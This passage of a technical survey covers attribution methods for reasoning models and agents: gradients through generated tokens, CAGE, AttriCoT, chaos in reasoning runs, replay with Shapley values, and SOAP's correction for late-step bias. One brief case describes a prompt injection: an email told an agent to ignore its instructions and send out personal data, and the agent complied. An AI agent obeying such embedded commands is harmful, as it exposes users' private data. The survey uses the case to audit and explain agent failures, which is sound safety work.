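A modified average can recover some of the effects that cancel in an ordinary one. Ostrow and colleagues multiply each Jacobian by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging, which selects effects that oscillate from token to token at frequency $\omega$. With $\omega = \pi$, the table's second direction would return at full strength, but the third would still cancel because it changes sign between contexts.

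One can compare the direction of the same word's gradient on the actual prompt, $P^\top w$, with that of the lens vector, $\bar P_\ell^\top w$, to see what averaging removed for a given answer. If the directions differ, changing the activation along each in turn would show which matters more for that answer.

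## Generated reasoning and agents

A language model that reasons before it answers writes one token at a time and takes each new token back in as input. A thousand tokens of reasoning are a thousand recurrent steps, which is long enough for a Jacobian product to collapse onto a few dominant directions. But an ordinary gradient never contains this product, because at the end of each step the model chooses a single token from a list of probabilities. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

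To explain an answer, one runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and treats every generated token as fixed input. Each route from the prompt to the answer then has one matrix per layer, however long the reasoning is. These routes carry the prompt's direct influence on the answer and the influence that passes through the model's vectors at the positions of the generated tokens. They leave out the prompt's effect on which tokens the model wrote, which can be most of the prompt's influence.

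### A three-token example

Suppose a prompt token has the value $x$, the model then writes a token $y$, and the score of its answer is

$$z = 0.1x + 3y, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $x = 1$, the model writes $y = 1$ and the answer scores 3.1. The gradient of this score with respect to the prompt token is 0.1, because $y$ is held fixed.

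| Changing $x$ from 1 to 0 | $y$ | Change in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient's prediction | 1 | −0.1 |
| Actual effect, keeping the old $y$ | 1 | −0.1 |
| Actual effect, letting the model write $y$ again | 0 | −3.1 |

The gradient predicts the effect of the first intervention exactly but misses 97% of the effect of the second. The first intervention is the one to use for finding out what the answer takes from the prompt once the reasoning is there, while explaining why the whole run turned out as it did requires the second.

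If the model samples its tokens at random, the average answer over many runs does have a useful derivative. Suppose it writes $y = 1$ with probability $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{2-4x})$. The average score is $0.1x + 3p(x)$, and its derivative at $x = 1$ is 1.36 instead of 0.1. One can estimate this derivative from samples with an identity familiar from reinforcement learning:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[z] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} + z\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial x}\right].$$

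The second term accounts for the missing route. For a long text, it becomes a sum over every generated token, which makes the estimate noisy. It also describes the average across runs rather than the run the user saw.

### Linking the generated sentences

One way to restore the route for a single run is to score the generated tokens too and then join the scores into chains. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call their version of this CAGE. It starts from any method that scores all the earlier tokens for one generated token. Most existing methods keep only the scores of the prompt tokens and add them up over the part of the output that needs explaining. CAGE also keeps the scores of earlier generated tokens. It replaces negative scores with zero and divides each token's scores by their sum:

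$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\max(s_{t,i},\,0)}{\sum_j \max(s_{t,j},\,0)} .$$

The total influence of one token on another is then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1} .$$

The first term contains direct links, the second contains chains of two links, and so on. The sum is finite because every link points back in time. In the three-token example, the prompt token gets credit for its own small contribution and for everything that $y$ contributed.

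Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE at the sentence level on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic word problems and measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the attribution lies within 50% of an equal share. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%, and did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains differed greatly between scoring methods, two of which appear here.

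| Scores | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, prompt only | 0.551 | 0.160 | 0.382 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients with CAGE | 0.635 | 0.151 | 0.414 | 0.580 |
| Replacing sentences, prompt only | 0.237 | 0.262 | 0.191 | 0.230 |
| Replacing sentences with CAGE | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.442 | 0.425 |

The average gain is about 90% when the scores come from replacing sentences but only about 4% when they come from integrated gradients. The missing links may matter less for gradients, or gradients may estimate those links badly, and the coverage results don't show which.

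The deletion tests are more convincing. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems. However, these tests score the original output rather than having the model write a new answer.

### Could a long chain forget what it explains?

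CAGE's weights are non-negative, like those of the relevance rules that produced the same heat map for a cat and a dog. Walker and Ewetz cite relevance propagation and Guided Backprop as precedents for discarding negative scores, and attention rollout as a precedent for the normalization. In earlier tests, versions of all three methods lost their dependence on the query, and CAGE might lose it too in a long piece of reasoning.

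A model might keep separate totals of apples and oranges and rewrite both lines in every round. In this example, CAGE attributes 80% of each new apples line to the previous apples line and 20% to the previous oranges line, perhaps because the shared format makes the new line more probable. The split is reversed for the oranges line. Each round then shrinks the difference between the two lines' attributions to the prompt to 60% of its previous size. After ten rounds, CAGE attributes 50.3% of the apples total to the apples in the prompt and 49.7% to the oranges, although changing the number of oranges would not change the apples total.

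Rereading the prompt would limit the collapse, as it did for puzzle solvers that receive the puzzle at every step. If 30% of each line's score comes directly from its own sentence in the prompt and the rest is divided as before, the shares settle at about 76% and 24%.

This is an inference from the mathematics of non-negative products, and it needs testing. Walker and Ewetz did not compare the explanations of different outputs as the text grew longer. Their coverage measure could not reveal a collapse either, because a map that gives every prompt sentence the same score gets the maximum coverage score as long as the irrelevant sentences do not outnumber the relevant ones. A better test would be to explain two unrelated sentences late in a long generated text and measure the angle between their prompt scores, then change the prompt, regenerate the text, and check which of the two sentences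 changed.

Allowing negative scores is not an easy fix. When Walker and Ewetz allowed them and also removed the normalization, some values exploded or cancelled in the wrong places. On Qwen 3 8B, with scores from replacing sentences, one deletion measure worsened from 0.250 to 0.332 (lower is better). With integrated gradients multiplied by attention, the results hardly changed. Walker and Ewetz did not try signed scores with normalization, which is closer to the signed relevance rule that survived in deep image classifiers.

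### Removing one step at a time

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), estimates the links without derivatives. It divides the question, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences. It then removes one unit at a time, runs the remaining text through the model, and records how much the average log-probability per token of each later unit falls. A linear model turns these changes into scores. The number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of units, because each pass measures the effect on every later unit at once. For a text of 100 units, about 100 passes are enough to estimate nearly 5,000 links.

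AttriCoT uses no gradients, so a Jacobian product can't make its scores vanish or collapse, and the scores don't assume that changes are small. In the one-unit latch, where the gradient was practically zero, a comparison of this kind would have shown the early input's full effect. But AttriCoT keeps the later text fixed, so it measures direct links like those in CAGE's graph. In the three-token example, its scores would show that $x$ affects $y$ and that $y$ affects $z$, but the score for $x$'s effect on $z$ would still be small.

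Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences, on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed up to a fifth of the preceding units in order of importance and measured how far the log-probability of the unit being explained fell. AttriCoT did better in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its lead over the better version of Thought Anchors ranged from 3% to 19%. The test favours AttriCoT somewhat, because it measures almost the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. They also tested a method that changes attention weights, which takes less compute but did much worse. They did not test a gradient method.

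The scores suggest that the question's influence, relative to that of earlier reasoning, is greatest on the first few units. Its share then falls but rises again between roughly 50% and 80% of the way through the reasoning. Wei and colleagues think that the models have reached an answer by then and are checking it against the question, but have yet to confirm this. If they are right, an attribution method that always gives less credit to more distant text would be wrong about these models.

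### Runs that stay together and then part

All these methods score a text that already exists. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) examines what happens when the text can change. It runs a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters many times, with tiny random changes to the prompt's embeddings. The model always takes the most probable next token, so its choice of tokens is not random.

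In about 90% of pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first, while the distance between their hidden states could shrink. Then one run chose a different token, that token entered the input of every later step, and the runs quickly separated. Jaca and colleagues tried to fit a steady exponential growth rate, as for an ordinary chaotic system, but the fits were generally poor. They recommend counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

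A gradient computed with the original run's tokens held fixed applies only while the original and perturbed runs produce the same text. It doesn't measure how far they diverge afterwards. The gradient of the difference between the top two tokens' logits can show when a small change to the prompt embeddings would switch the chosen token. For example, if the logits differ by 0.001 and the gradient of that difference with respect to the prompt embeddings has length 5, a change of about 0.0002 in the right direction is enough to reverse the choice. We can only find out what the model writes after that by running it.

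An experiment that varied the model's attention span shows how the small change survives until the jump. The runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself, but they separated almost at once with very short spans. With intermediate spans they stayed together, because identical new tokens soon filled the span and the altered prompt dropped out of it. With long spans the prompt stayed inside the span, and the runs separated after a delay.

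Jaca and colleagues interpret their results as signatures of chaos. The jumps are weaker evidence for this than they may appear, since any system that makes discrete choices can jump when a score crosses a threshold, as the latch did without being chaotic. The changes to the prompt were also about as small as the rounding steps of 16-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, so rounding may have influenced where some runs diverged. These experiments used a single small model. Whether the runs are chaotic hardly matters for attribution, because either way the old run's gradient no longer describes the new run after the first different token.

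### What made the agent do that?

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, for example by searching the web, reading emails or changing a booking. Its trajectory is the record of its messages, actions and results. Tools add another break in the gradient's path, because a booking database, for example, lies outside the network and its response has no derivative with respect to the agent's request.

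In Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, the explanation has two stages. The first reveals the trajectory one component at a time and measures how much each new component raises the log-probability of the action:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}) .$$

The second stage scores individual sentences within the components with the largest gains. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely, and also if the sentence alone makes the action likely. The second criterion is useful when two sentences contain the same information, because removing only one of them has little effect.

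In one case, an agent with access to private emails received a message with a command to ignore its instructions and send out personal data, and the agent complied. The method correctly identified the email, then the sentence containing the malicious command.

Qian and colleagues tested eight trajectories from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a sentence as correct only if all five human annotators had marked it. The method's top sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the difference is probably just two cases. Gradient saliency ran out of memory on the long trajectories, which is unrelated to the gradient's direction or size, so its results cover only the cases it finished.

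*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark of 1,351 trajectories in which an agent did its task, did something unsafe or refused a request. A language model labelled the main cause for each trajectory, and people reviewed the labels. The paper tests incremental attribution (the same gain $g_i$) and leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time, but no gradient method. Incremental attribution ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of trajectories, and leave-one-out did so in 53.7%.

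The table shows these success rates separately for causes that came directly before the action and causes that came earlier.

| Behaviour | Incremental, directly before | Incremental, earlier | Leave-one-out, directly before | Leave-one-out, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did its task | 100% | 46.9% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | 41.3% | 30.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 18.0% | 12.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |

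Accuracy falls with distance for both methods. Neither uses a derivative, so long Jacobian products can't be the reason. Chen and colleagues point to the extra steps between cause and action, which offer other plausible explanations. The 100% scores are less impressive than they look because those trajectories had only two candidates, the system's instructions and the user's request.

Redundant information may explain some of the disagreement between the methods. If a user's message and a later tool result both contain the address that an agent needs, incremental attribution gives the credit to the message, because it came first. Leave-one-out gives neither much credit, because the address is still available when either one is removed.

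### Gradients that answer a particular question

By September 2026 there was also a gradient method for agents, described in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that one action can have several explanations. When an agent cancels a reservation, the airline's policy may explain why it was allowed to cancel, while the user's first message explains which reservation it cancelled.

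Their method turns the user's question into a contrast. To ask where the reservation number came from, it compares the real action with an alternative that does not commit to that number. It gives both to a small open model as options A and B and differentiates the difference between the two options' logits. A second prompt with the labels swapped reduces any preference for A or B. The score of token $i$ is

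$$w_i = \big|\nabla_{e_i} J\big|_1 \, \exp(R_i/\tau) ,$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding, $J$ is the average logit difference, $R_i$ is the similarity between the token and the question, and $\tau$ controls how much that similarity counts.

The small models' gradients were informative even though these models had not produced the actions. On 1,041 questions about the actions of GPT-4.1 agents, the method with the 2-billion-parameter Granite 3.3 ranked the correct source first 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the best alternative. With Qwen3.5-2B, the method ranked the correct source first less often than leave-one-out (38% versus 45%), but included it in the top three more often. It was also about four to five times as fast as leave-one-out because it needs two forward passes and one backward pass instead of about 41 forward passes.

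Liu and colleagues report that the rankings adapt to fine changes in the question. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the gradients stay distinct, because the similarity term $R_i$ changes with the question even if the gradient does not. Changing the question also changes the text of the options, and therefore the Jacobians. Testing for directional collapse would require dropping the similarity term, keeping the text the same, and differentiating several outputs from a single pass.

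### Running the agent again

The most direct way to include everything a gradient omits is to repeat a step and let the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) draws a new action from the same model at one step, reruns the rest several times, and measures how often the run still ends badly.

The results are easy to misread because repeating an early step also repeats everything after it. For example, suppose an agent takes three steps and the outcome depends only on step 2, where it makes a bad decision 30% of the time. After a run that ended badly, repeating from step 1 or step 2 lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 100% to 30%, while repeating step 3 changes nothing. Steps 1 and 2 therefore look equally responsible, even though step 1 didn't affect the outcome. To avoid this, Shah chooses the latest step whose repetition still makes a statistically clear difference,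 which is step 2 here.

That rule can't divide responsibility between steps. Suppose a run ends badly only if two steps both go wrong, each with a probability of 30%. Repeating either one lowers the chance of a bad outcome by 0.7, but repeating both lowers it by only 0.91, so the separate effects add up to too much. Shapley values solve this by averaging a step's effect over all the combinations of other steps one could keep or repeat. Each of the two steps then gets

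$$\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.09) + (1-0.3)\big] = 0.455 .$$

In a simulation of this case, the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. Shah validated the method only on such simulations, where the true cause is known. Using it on real agents is harder because some actions, such as sending a payment, can't safely be repeated twenty times.

To show how unreliable simpler methods are, Shah cites results on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed agent runs, where the best methods found the step that introduced the decisive error about 14% of the time. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method called SOAP has since reached 47.6% on the benchmark's algorithm-generated runs and 34.5% on its hand-crafted ones. The hand-crafted runs average 52 turns, compared with 9 for the algorithm-generated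 runs, so the 34.5% is arguably more impressive.

### Why late steps look worse

SOAP's designers noticed that methods that score each step separately tend to pick a step after the one that caused the failure. The message in which an agent clicks the wrong link may look ordinary. The steps that follow are full of error messages, failed retries and contradictory reasoning, so they look much worse than the click that caused them. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination.

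SOAP first gives each step a base score $S$ by comparing its representation in an open model with those of steps from other failed runs. It then passes some of the later steps' scores back to the steps they depend on:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}} ,$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$. In this invented example, $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the decisive mistake is at step 2.

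| Step | Base score | Attention from steps 2, 3 and 4 | Average of later scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, request | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| 2, wrong click | 2.4 | –, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.19 | 3.72 |
| 3, retry | 1.5 | –, –, 0.1 | 2.80 | 3.18 |
| 4, wrong answer | 2.8 | none | 0 | 2.80 |

The base score is highest for the wrong answer at the end, and the final score is highest for the click. The retry's score also rises a lot, because the formula divides by the total attention. The second-to-last step always receives the last step's full score as its average, even if the last step gave it almost no attention.

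On the algorithm-generated runs in Who&When, this correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. A plain penalty for late steps raised it only to 40.7%, so the improvement depends on which earlier steps the attention points to. The benefit was much smaller elsewhere, such as on another benchmark where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 61.8%. SOAP builds its reference set without step labels but uses labelled runs to choose its settings.

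Vanishing saliency in LSTMs also favours late steps, but there the cause is that the gradient shrinks on its way back, which makes the early scores too small. In a failed agent run, no gradient is involved, and the late scores are high because something really is wrong with the late steps. Enlarging early gradients would therefore not fix the contamination of late steps by an earlier mistake, and passing error scores backward would not repair a vanished gradient. To test for contamination, one can correct the suspected mistake and run the agent again. If the retries disappear, the mistake caused them.

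A late emphasis can also reflect how a model uses its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) multiplied attention weights by their gradients and averaged the results over whole reasoning steps. In the deeper layers of several models, the final summary of a wrong solution drew mostly on itself and the last few steps, while correct solutions kept stronger links to earlier reasoning. They then changed the models to preserve more of the earlier context, and accuracy improved without retraining. This suggests that the weak links were at least partly a real fault in the models, which correcting the saliency map would have hidden, though the change might have helped for other reasons.

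### Has anyone measured collapse in an agent?

None of the papers reviewed here measures Jacobian collapse in an agent. Jaca and colleagues measured how strongly individual parts of a language model amplify small changes, but they did not follow the product of Jacobians across generated tokens. SOAP uses singular directions, but these come from the steps' representations, not from a Jacobian. Scoring steps by the leading directions gave an accuracy of only 12.7% on the algorithm-generated runs, compared with 39.2% for a better-chosen range, possibly because the leading directions mostly reflect common formats and writing styles.

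An agent's whole run has no ordinary Jacobian product to measure, because every token choice and tool call interrupts the gradient. The usual comparison of queries would still work within one pass over a recorded trajectory, where the queries would be the logits of several actions the agent might have chosen at the same point.
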